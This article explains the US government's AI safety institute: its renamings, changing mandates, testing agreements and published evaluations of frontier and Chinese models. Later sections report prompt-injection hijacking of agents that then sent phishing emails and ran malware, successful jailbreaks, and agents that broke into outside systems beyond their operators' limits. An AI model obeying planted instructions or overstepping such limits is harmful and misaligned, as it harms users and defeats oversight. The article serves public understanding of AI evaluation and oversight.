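# A national AI safety institute for the United States: its mandate, its structure and the dispute over its scope

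## How governments came to set up AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a small government body with a mostly technical staff. It tests the most capable AI models, works on better testing methods, and advises other parts of the state on the results. It usually cannot license a model, fine a developer or stop a release. The United States has had one since November 2023, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name in three years. It exists by executive decision, not by statute, and its purpose is disputed. Some want Congress to write it into law as a voluntary science center. Others want it to focus on national security, to have the power to block dangerous releases, or to leave most testing to private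 organizations.

### What the institutes do, and why NIST

The institutes concentrate on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. Each major release changes which models qualify, so the work is continuous. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the training and filters that should make the model refuse dangerous requests. In October 2026, for instance, the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with the US institute. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the questions concern chemistry that can be used for either useful or harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on them to see how accurately each one answered and whether it judged the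 danger as an expert would.

Scale kept the questions private because a model that has seen a test during training can score well without having the skill being tested. Scale sells testing tools, so it has an interest in governments wanting their own tests. The technical point is still correct, and it is one reason governments cannot simply rely on the scores that developers publish.

Pre-deployment testing is evaluation of a model by an outside body before release, while the developer can still fix a fault or hold the model back. The outside body can test an unreleased model only if the developer grants access or a law requires the developer to grant it. The United States uses voluntary agreements, contracts under which a developer gives the government access that no law requires. The institute's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*,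 lists making these agreements among the institute's tasks.

A standard is an agreed, written way of making or measuring something, and it binds nobody until a law or a contract refers to it. Engineers settled the standards for screw threads long ago. How to measure the help that a chatbot gives to a would-be poisoner is still an open matter. Testers call this help uplift, meaning assistance beyond what the user already knew, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) accompanied a draft document on which the agency asked for public comment as late as 24 November 2026. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.)

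NIST is a natural home for this sort of work because it already does similar work in many other fields. It calibrates instruments, supplies reference materials, runs time services and has an office of weights and measures. The menus of its AI topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017, retitled in 2026), list the full range. NIST does not regulate AI, so it cannot punish a company that gives it a model. That probably makes companies more willing to cooperate, but it also limits the consequences of a bad result.

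### Two early proposals

The idea that governments should measure AI themselves predates ChatGPT. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described how technical progress kept catching governments off guard. Their examples included face recognition by firms such as Clearview AI, deepfakes, biased vision and language systems, and recommendation engines that radicalized their users. In each case, companies had released a product before officials had any regular way to examine it. Whittlestone and Clark pointed out that governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but for AI they relied on convening experts from time to time, a process "too ad-hoc and slow" to keep up.

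They proposed that governments first decide what they were uncertain about and find or build a test to measure it, then repeat the test to monitor changes. For example, if officials saw that AI tools for attacking computer systems were developing much faster than tools for defending them, they could act to correct the balance. Governments would measure both systems already on sale and the research behind the next ones, using public benchmark scores, the size of training datasets and the amount of computation each result needed.

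NIST had set a precedent in 2019, when it evaluated more than a hundred face recognition systems from a range of companies and found that they performed markedly worse for some demographic groups than for others. It also published some 1,200 additional pages of technical analysis. Whittlestone and Clark wanted audits of that kind to run continuously. They also wanted the government to set the objectives and control the core data, even where universities or firms did part of the work. They feared that companies would otherwise capture the standards, "mark their own work" and fund measurement schemes that served narrow commercial interests.

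In a footnote to their 2021 proposal, the two authors wrote that governments would analyze what was commercially available and would not seek privileged access to corporate information. This now looks like the weak point of the plan. Such analysis was enough for face recognition, since anyone could buy the product and test it on a set of photographs. It falls short for frontier models, because the version that matters most for safety is often an unreleased one that only the developer has. The institutes that governments later founded have had to negotiate for privileged access.

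On 20 April 2023, Clark's company, Anthropic, published *An AI Policy Tool for Today*, which urged Congress to fund NIST's work on measuring AI. Anthropic argued that developers cannot foresee everything, because some abilities of large models emerge abruptly as training is scaled up and some risks come to light only after release. Even if developers could, it argued, the field had no widely agreed method for measuring what they foresaw. NIST had more than a century of experience in building such methods. It had run face recognition tests and produced the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. Researchers also knew it for the handwritten characters and numbers behind MNIST, a dataset that helped advance computer vision in the 1990s.

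In the accompanying memo, Anthropic asked for 22 more positions and $15 million more than in fiscal year 2023, which would have doubled the staff working on AI at NIST. The agency had already requested about half of those positions and a third of the money. Clark told VentureBeat that this was "a thing we could do today that doesn't require anything too wild". More drastic proposals that spring included a new federal regulator for AI and a temporary pause in development, which an open letter called for. A developer had obvious reasons to prefer a better-funded measurement agency to either, but Anthropic presented measurement as a precondition of good regulation, not as a substitute for it.

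Both proposals responded to the same problem, that hardly anyone outside the companies could test a frontier model in depth. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, an early comparison of the new bodies, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) write that safety evaluations took off in late 2022 and early 2023, within the industry and a few non-profit research groups. The non-profits could not keep pace with the companies on their own.

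*The Closing Window* (2026) goes further in its case for government monitoring, calling for mandatory reporting of AI capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, and for legal protection for whistleblowers. It argues that a developer could otherwise train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed. It also concedes that benchmarks often miss important capabilities, a problem that giving a monitoring body legal powers would not reduce.

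### Bletchley and the founding of the institutes

The UK government was the first to act, announcing a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, the same month as Anthropic's appeal. The taskforce had £100 million in initial funding and was to focus on the most advanced models. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November. On 1 and 2 November, it also hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park.

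The participating governments signed a declaration there that in effect defined the new institutes' subject. They saw particular risks in highly capable general-purpose models, which they called the "frontier" of AI, and distinguished deliberate misuse from failures of human control over the systems. They were most concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and added that frontier systems might amplify disinformation.

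This focus covered only a small part of what people feared about AI, and Araujo and colleagues defend its narrowness. Agencies that already oversee medicine or finance can deal with AI in their own fields, they argue, but the most advanced models change so quickly that a government needs a dedicated group just to keep up. Some analysts complained that such specialization neglects fairness and bias, and others that it neglects innovation and national competitiveness. Both complaints have political backers in the United States.

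The US effort began with Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened. The order's theme was "the safe, secure, and trustworthy development" of AI, as quoted in The National (2026). In November his administration announced the US AI Safety Institute and placed it within NIST. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, the institute was meant to assess AI risks, publish safety benchmarks and bring outside organizations together in a consortium. Congress had not established the institute by law, so a later administration could rename or redirect it without a congressional vote.

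Elizabeth Kelly, from the economic policy staff of Biden's White House, became the US institute's first director in February 2024. In April, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo expanded the leadership team, adding Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. Christiano had pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgments of its answers. The UK institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had done much of the early work on having AI systems debate one another so that a human judge can catch their errors. Researchers of this standing seldom work for governments, and Araujo and colleagues think the focus on frontier technical work helped attract them.

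The consortium also dates from February 2024, when more than 200 companies, universities and other organizations joined. It continued after the institute was renamed. In late May 2026 NIST renamed the consortium too, called for new members and said it would "continue some of its previous work", The National reported. NIST says the consortium now focuses on AI innovation and adoption, with six task groups on measurement and evaluation.

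### The first wave compared

Japan set up its institute in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues group the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" of technically staffed government bodies that focus on the safety of advanced models rather than AI policy in general. They counted seven jurisdictions with a comparable body by October 2024. The European Union's AI Office, which opened in early 2024, is the most instructive contrast. It evaluates general-purpose models much as an institute does, but it also enforces a law. The table follows their account of the situation in 2024.

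| Body | Host | Main tasks | Power to regulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Evaluations, research, international coordination | None |
| US AI Safety Institute | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Evaluations, standards | None |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry | Surveys of AI safety, study of evaluation methods, standards; no research and development of its own | None |
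| EU AI Office | European Commission | Regulation under the EU AI Act, codes of practice, evaluations | Yes, across the EU market |

The three institutes without powers differed more in practice than they appear to in the table. By the autumn of 2024 only the UK institute had published substantial work on evaluations. Its staff had tested whether models could help with cyberattacks, supply expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, or carry out sequences of actions on their own. They had also tested whether users could bypass the models' safeguards with prompts, a practice known as jailbreaking. The UK institute also publicly released its testing software, Inspect. The US institute had the most detailed plans and a draft guide to managing the misuse of powerful models, but it had published no overview of its own tests. It had about a dozen staff and $10 million, while the UK institute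 had dozens of researchers and around £100 million, which alone could explain much of the difference. Japan's institute intended to draw on evaluations that other institutes had developed.

Governments created bodies to test AI models but did not give them the power to act on the results. Araujo and colleagues see advantages in this arrangement. An office that makes no binding decisions needs less procedure, can move faster, and avoids some of the political fights over an economically important industry. They suggest that companies still gave the institutes access to their models because refusing might have led to stronger enforcement. This is plausible but hard to test. If access does depend on the fear of regulation, it would probably weaken under a government that rules regulation out. Araujo and colleagues also report analysts' worries that the institutes duplicate the work of existing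 standards bodies, and that their close relations with the companies, though productive, could affect their impartiality.

### The international network

In November 2024 the US government convened the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (renamed in 2025), lists the network's members in July 2026 as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The list includes all seven jurisdictions from the 2024 count but not China. A Chinese AI Safety Network exists, but in 2024 Araujo and colleagues could find relatively little government involvement in it.

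The members met in Seoul in the summer of 2026, alongside a major machine learning conference, and compared tools and the difficulties of evaluating AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. They also completed their first joint guidance on good practice in evaluation, about twenty months after the San Francisco meeting. An Associated Press report of November 2026, published in Spanish by N+ as *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA*, describes the American member as having no permanent leader and about an eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget.

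The network has also changed its name, to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The word "safety" no longer appears in its name or in those of the UK and US institutes, which both belonged to the first wave of institutes. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues had wondered whether France, which was turning the summit series into an "AI Action Summit", might start a second wave more interested in innovation.

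### The three names of the US institute

The American institute was renamed after the change of government. The Republicans' 2024 platform promised to repeal Biden's order, saying it "hinders AI innovation", and President Donald Trump revoked it in his first week back in office. On 29 May 2025 two sources told Axios that the institute would become the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, and one of them had seen a draft press release that left its duties largely unchanged (*AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*, 2025). Five days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name, without the word "safety", in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. The institute stayed at NIST.

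The institute received its third name after Trump directed federal agencies in September 2026 to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed it. Researchers use the term for a hypothetical AI that surpasses human beings in every domain. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* reproduces a passage of the order that instead applies it to the technologies federal law already defines as artificial intelligence. An "SI system" in a NIST document of late 2026 is therefore any AI system, and the new name did not by itself change what the institute may test.

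- November 2023 to 3 June 2025: US AI Safety Institute (US AISI).
- 3 June 2025 to the early autumn of 2026: Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- In use by 12 October 2026, the date of the news report CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, and still in use at NIST on 24 November 2026: Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

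## What the US institute has been told to do, 2023 to 2026

The institute's two name changes are a poor guide to how its work has changed. Its instructions are spread across presidential orders, a memorandum, a cabinet secretary's statement, a policy plan and a set of slides. Bills in Congress would put some of the tasks into law, but for now a president can replace any of these documents in a day. One of them lasted less than a week after its author's term ended.

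### Biden's order, the institute's own plan and the security memorandum

The Biden administration announced the institute within days of Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023. The order did not mention the institute, and Biden assigned the work to NIST, with most of it due within 270 days. NIST was to write a generative AI companion to its AI Risk Management Framework. Generative AI systems produce text, images or other content. The agency was also to write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and to start building benchmarks for capabilities that could cause harm, for example in cybersecurity and biosecurity.

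The order focused mainly on "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. As examples of the threat, the definition listed helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The institute's instructions have included weapons and cyberattacks ever since, but have included evasion of control less consistently.

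Biden's order also told the Commerce Department to require reports from developers of the largest models, which was the closest any of these documents came to compulsion. The requirement rested on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct industry for national defense. Developers had to disclose their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of red-team tests done under NIST's guidance. Until Commerce set a different threshold, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, more than any known model had used at the time. NIST was to write the test guidance but could not demand anything from developers, and another part of the department would collect the results.

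Much of the order dealt with other harms, including discrimination, fraud, loss of privacy and damage to workers. NIST's companion document on generative AI, published in July 2024, listed twelve risks, including harmful bias, false information and environmental damage as well as help with weapons. Work on these other harms belonged mainly to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, an older and larger unit that maintains the risk framework. It was never the core of the new institute's work, a fact that both sides of the later dispute over fairness tend to overlook.

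The institute published its own strategic vision in May 2024, with three goals: to advance the science of AI safety, to develop and spread good safety practice, and to support other organizations working on the problem. Under the first goal, it planned to test advanced models before release. The vision covered risks to individuals and the public as well as to national security. It also included potential and emerging risks, so the institute could study harms before they occurred. Its leaders also argued that safety work, including testing, would lead to wider use of AI because people adopt technology they trust.

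Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 was much more specific. It made the institute the government's primary point of contact with private AI developers for voluntary testing, both before and after release. Within 180 days the institute was to seek tests of at least two frontier models before their developers released them. The memorandum listed what the testers should look for:

- help with offensive cyber operations
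- faster development of biological or chemical weapons
- malicious behavior that a model carries out on its own
- the ability to automate the building of other models with such capabilities

The institute also had to write guidance for developers covering some societal risks, such as the use of models to harass or impersonate people. Each year it had to report its findings to the president through his national security adviser. The memorandum assigned classified testing to the National Security Agency for cyber risks and to the Energy Department for nuclear ones. So a Democratic administration had turned the institute toward national security seven months before "safety" was removed from its name. Most of the memorandum's deadlines fell in the spring of 2025, after Biden had left office.

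### From revocation to a new list of tasks

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made American dominance in AI the aim of policy and called for systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The new order assigned the institute no tasks, but it directed officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order, including the security memorandum that order had called for, and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. Trump also asked for an action plan within 180 days.

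The revocation removed the instruction behind the reporting duty, the only part of the system that did not depend on the companies' consent. The institute had no powers of its own for the revocation to remove.

The Commerce Department gave the institute new instructions in a statement of June 2025. In it, Commerce Secretary Lutnick complained that national security had long served as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The six tasks listed below his remarks are worded more neutrally, and several are familiar. The institute would be "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing, which nearly repeats the wording of Biden's memorandum. It would make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, and help write guidelines and voluntary standards. It would also work with the defense,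 energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies.

The new parts of the mandate concerned other countries. Lutnick told the institute to assess adversaries' AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition. It was to look for backdoors, which are hidden ways of making a system misbehave, and for "malign foreign influence" in those systems. It was also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" abroad and work for American dominance of international standards. Biden's documents had not made the institute an advocate for American companies against foreign regulators.

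The statement also drops societal harms and the two items in Biden's memorandum about models acting maliciously on their own or building other models. It uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name, and its six tasks concern security. The evaluations were to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". "Such as" leaves room for other subjects, but "demonstrable" probably matters more. Part of a measurement office's job is to find out whether a suspected risk can be demonstrated, and a strict reading would limit the institute to studying dangers that someone else had already shown to be real.

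Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, stressed the continuity. In a press release by MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the group's president, Brad Carson, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and asked Congress to give the institute enough resources and authority. The group had good reason to play down the break, since it needed Republican votes for a body that Biden had founded. Still, the texts support Carson on testing for weapons and cyber risks, though much less on the institute's international role.

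### The Action Plan and the five focus areas

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which recommended more than 90 actions, on 23 July 2025. More than 25 of them name NIST directly, according to slides that NIST (2026) presented to its outside advisory committee on 27 March 2026. The plan confirmed the institute's role in evaluating frontier models for national security risks. It recommended that the institute build these evaluations with the security agencies, keep them up to date, and help other agencies test the systems they use.

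Some of the tasks had no counterpart under Biden. The plan called for security standards for AI data centers. It also called for research and, where appropriate, published evaluations on how closely the answers of Chinese frontier models followed Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship. NIST was to bring together companies, agencies and academics in fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture to speed up national standards and measure how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks. It was also to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework. Eight months later, NIST still listed the revised framework as future work.

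The plan returned in a small way to human control of AI. It proposed a research program on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control systems and resistance to attack. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, was to lead the program, with the institute taking part.

In the March 2026 slides, NIST summed up the institute's work in five focus areas: supporting the spread of AI through the American economy, shaping conditions abroad in favor of American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting the secure deployment of American AI, and protecting that AI from adversaries. The list does not mention that the institute tests models for help with biological weapons, which NIST describes a few slides later under national security evaluations in the cyber, chemical and biological domains. The focus areas describe the purposes the testing is supposed to serve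 and leave out much of what the staff test for.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), followed on 2 June and dealt with cyber risks.

### "Super intelligence" and the third name

Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the word "artificial" made AI "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. A week later he signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* reprints the full text and links the change of name to public hostility toward AI, citing a poll in which 71 percent of respondents wanted stricter guardrails.

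The order covers letters, websites, reports, policy papers and other executive branch documents that are not statutes. Agencies need not change existing regulations, contracts, grants or presidential orders. The order does not mention NIST or the institute, and it assigns no testing. NIST had updated its AI topic page by the following afternoon.

For now, the new term "super intelligence" keeps the existing legal definition of AI, which Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* gives as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. This definition is broad enough to include a spam filter. It has been in federal law since 1 January 2021, as Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* records, and Biden's 2023 order also used it. The legal definition of what the institute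 studies has therefore stayed the same through two administrations and three names.

The institute's tasks did not change when it took its third name in 2026. The page that NIST now keeps for the center has the same six tasks as the June 2025 statement, in the same order. The risks are the same, the agreements are still voluntary, and the passages on adversaries and foreign regulation are intact. "SI" has replaced "AI" throughout. Two sentences that named the Information Technology Laboratory as the institute's partner on standards now refer only to "NIST staff", though NIST may have made that edit before the renaming.

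Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition that reflects the abilities of today's most advanced systems, along with matching amendments to other laws. Mondaq's lawyers expect the changes to reach the statutes that authorize NIST's work on AI standards. A definition limited to the most capable systems could narrow that work considerably, but only Congress can enact it.

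### Changes of wording and changes of work

| Document | Risks named | Work ordered | Main client | Powers granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control; also bias, fraud, privacy, harm to workers | Guidelines, red-teaming methods, benchmarks | The public | None to NIST; Commerce to require reports from developers |
| Strategic vision, May 2024 | Present and emerging risks to individuals, the public and national security | Research, testing before release, good practice | The public | None |
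| National security memorandum, October 2024 | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, malicious autonomy, AI that builds AI; some societal misuse | Voluntary tests of at least two models, guidance, yearly report | Security agencies | None |
| Executive Order 14179, January 2025 | Ideological bias, barriers to American leadership | None for the institute; review of Biden's policies | Industry | None |
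| Lutnick's statement, June 2025 | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, backdoors, foreign influence | Voluntary tests, standards, study of foreign systems, resistance to foreign regulation | Industry | None |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, flaws and censorship in Chinese models | Security evaluations, tests of Chinese models, data center standards, productivity measures | Industry and security agencies | None |
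| Five focus areas, March 2026 | Adversaries, insecure deployment | Adoption, tracking of China, protection of American AI | Industry | None |
| Executive Order 14434, September 2026 | None | New terminology, proposal for a legal definition | None | None |

The last column varies least because no administration has let the institute compel a test or stop a release. The one binding requirement on developers came under a different part of the Commerce Department and lasted less than fifteen months. Every document that gives the institute a detailed list of things to test includes cyber and biological risks.

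The March 2026 slides also show that much of the institute's work carried over from the Biden years. The institute still chaired TRAINS, a taskforce on testing AI for national security risks that it had set up in November 2024. The taskforce's members included the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the departments responsible for energy, defense and homeland security. In January 2025 the institute had published experiments on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in the emails or files that an AI agent reads. For these experiments, staff had built a replica of an office software suite and filled it with thousands of realistic files. They later studied much the same question for a new purpose, building an automated system that searches for the most effective attacks and using it to compare American models with Chinese ones.

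The effect of removing fairness from the institute's instructions is harder to judge. The first tests that the institute published, jointly with its British counterpart in late 2024, covered biology, cyberattacks, software development and safeguards, but not bias. The removal therefore ended little testing that the institute was doing. The loss is more concrete for NIST as a whole, because organizations well beyond the AI companies use the risk framework that the agency must now rewrite.

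As a result of these additions, by March 2026 the institute was running what NIST called "rapid-fire" evaluations of Chinese frontier models. It was also preparing guidelines to help developers prevent distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on the outputs of theirs. The institute and the White House science office were holding round tables on what keeps hospitals, schools and banks from using AI, and the institute planned evaluation projects to lower those barriers. A safety institute might have done some of this, but probably not as a priority.

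By the time the institute announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026, it had renegotiated its earlier agreements with companies to fit Lutnick's directives, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The new agreements still provide for tests before release.

Biden's order gave evasion of human control as one of its three examples. It is missing from the June 2025 tasks and from the current page, but the institute still works on it. In the autumn of 2026, after several developers' agents had broken into outside systems during training or testing, the institute issued ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents, written with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. According to ExecutiveGov, they cover agents that act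 without instruction in ways that undermine their operators' limits. They recommend that developers watch for such behavior, shut it down, confirm that they have contained the agent before it resumes work, and notify the government. NIST justified the document by citing the Action Plan's line on incident response.

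## How the institute tests models, and what its published work has found

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. By then it had published detailed results for only a handful, mainly two joint tests with the British institute in late 2024 and a series on Chinese models that began in the autumn of 2025. ExecutiveGov reported that the institute drew partly on its own tests of frontier models when it helped write the incident practices of October 2026.

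### What the agreements provide

The institute signed its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* gives the main terms. Each company would give the institute access to its major new models before and after release. The institute and the companies would jointly research how to evaluate and reduce risks, and the institute, working with its British counterpart, planned to suggest safety improvements. NIST did not announce how long the access would last or what would happen if a company withheld a model. The agreements are memoranda of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes as not legally binding.

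The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which NIST announced on 5 May 2026, also cover joint research and testing before and after release. They allow tests in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. These evaluators also give feedback through the TRAINS taskforce, whose remit includes nuclear security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The taskforce's founding members included ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

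NIST says developers frequently supply versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. If a model refuses a dangerous question, testers cannot tell whether it could have answered. Outsiders who buy access to the released product constantly have this problem, so access to a less guarded version may be as useful to the institute as early access.

The companies get free security testing in return. OpenAI says it worked with the institute in July 2025 to find and fix vulnerabilities in its agents, including ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for the user. A company has more obvious reasons to want this testing than to want an assessment of whether its model could help someone build a weapon.

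### A test from start to finish

The best public description of the procedure is the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British institutes, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institutes had access to the model for a limited period before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024. Each ran its own tests of the model's abilities and safeguards, and the two discussed methods and results.

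To test models on biology, the US institute used part of LAB-Bench, a public set of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical biological research. Models already scored close to experts on textbook questions, so a slightly higher score on those would have revealed little. LAB-Bench also came with scores from PhD-level biologists for comparison.

The staff then ran early versions of the tests on a separate "development set" of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults in the setup that might have held the model back. They adjusted the prompts and test environments before running the full set. Real users have months to learn how to get the best out of a model, and the staff used these early runs to imitate some of that learning in a short time.

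In many of the tests the model worked as an agent, in a loop:

1. The testing software sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of every step so far.
2. The model replies with its reasoning and a proposed action.
3. The software turns the proposal into a command, executes it in an isolated computing environment and adds the outcome to the record.

The loop repeats until the model finishes the task or runs out of steps. For cyber tasks, the tools included a command line, a Python interpreter and Ghidra, a program for taking compiled software apart.

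Where a user can easily check success, the institutes counted a task as solved if at least one of several attempts succeeded. This suits hacking, since an attacker who fails can try again. The institutes then compared the new Claude with its predecessor and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. The staff tuned their agents mainly for Claude so that they wouldn't miss a jump in dangerous ability, and accepted that this would make the scores a poor guide to which model was better.

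The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the model's release and published them on 19 November. They warned readers not to take the results as a sign that the model was safe or fit to release. The British institute withheld its biology findings, so the published biology results come only from the American institute.

### What the 2024 tests found

The summary of US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* shows that the model performed similarly to its rivals in most respects. Claude solved 13 of 40 public cybersecurity challenges (32.5 percent), while the best reference model solved 14 (35 percent). The institutes calculated the standard error, a measure of how much a score might shift with a different sample of tasks, by dividing the spread of the task scores by the square root of the number of tasks. With 40 tasks and a score near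 one third, the standard error is about seven percentage points, far more than the 2.5-point gap between the models.

The model did better at improving other AI models. It averaged 57 percent, against 48 percent for the best reference model, on a scale where 100 percent is the best improvement that humans had achieved. It scored well below human experts on most kinds of biology question, but it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences when the US institute gave it bioinformatics software. A test without that software would not have shown this, and it is unclear which other tools would have raised the scores further. Publicly available jailbreaks got past the model's safeguards in most of the US institute's attempts.

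In December 2024 US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a similar report on OpenAI's o1. In the rehearsal, the early version they received had serious trouble calling tools and formatting its answers. The staff altered their agents, ran the full tests, found remaining faults, and ran everything again. They cautioned that a version better suited to using tools might have scored higher. Cyber specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) read transcripts of the runs and judged how realistic the tasks were.

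The two institutes both used sound methods, but their results ranked o1's hacking ability differently against other models. On the same 40 American challenges, with ten attempts at each, o1 solved 45 percent and the best reference model solved 35 percent. On the British institute's easier tasks, o1 solved 79 percent and the best reference model solved 90 percent. At the next level of difficulty, both solved 46 percent.

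Joint testing was still new in October and November 2024, when the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran three standard benchmarks on the same model, Llama 3.1 405B. Their technical staff met every week. NIST notes that they knew some of the benchmarks were already too easy, but their aim was to learn how to run a test together.

### The first evaluations of Chinese models

The institute can test an open-weight model without an agreement with its developer, because the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone can download and run the model. Several leading Chinese companies release their models this way. In September 2025 the institute published its first large comparison, in which it tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American models on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that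 the best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

The gap was wider in the security tests. In simulated tasks, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their data. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. Under a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. The institute also measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, though whether a technical agency should test for this is disputed.

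Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the report showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The security tests do not quite support such a general conclusion. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* points out that the institute ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights rather than through the company's online service. A company that sells access to a model can add filters, which the downloaded weights lack. The results therefore describe the risk to a business that runs DeepSeek's models on its own machines without extra protection. That is a realistic case, but other customers might face a different risk.

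Two months later the institute tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. The size of the improvement varied by benchmark. On Cybench, the set of challenges used in the 2024 tests, the two Chinese models tied at 40 percent, far behind GPT-5 at 73.5 percent. On CVE-Bench, another cyber benchmark, Kimi scored 50.5 percent and DeepSeek 36.7 percent. Kimi scored higher than every other model in the comparison, including GPT-5, on problems from the Stanford Math Tournament.

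### How far behind was DeepSeek V4 Pro?

The institute's most quoted number comes from its April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which found that the model trailed the American frontier by about eight months. CAISI (2026) tested the model on nine benchmarks in five domains, scoring it by the percentage of tasks solved. It compared the model mainly with three American models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

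| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (partly estimated) |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
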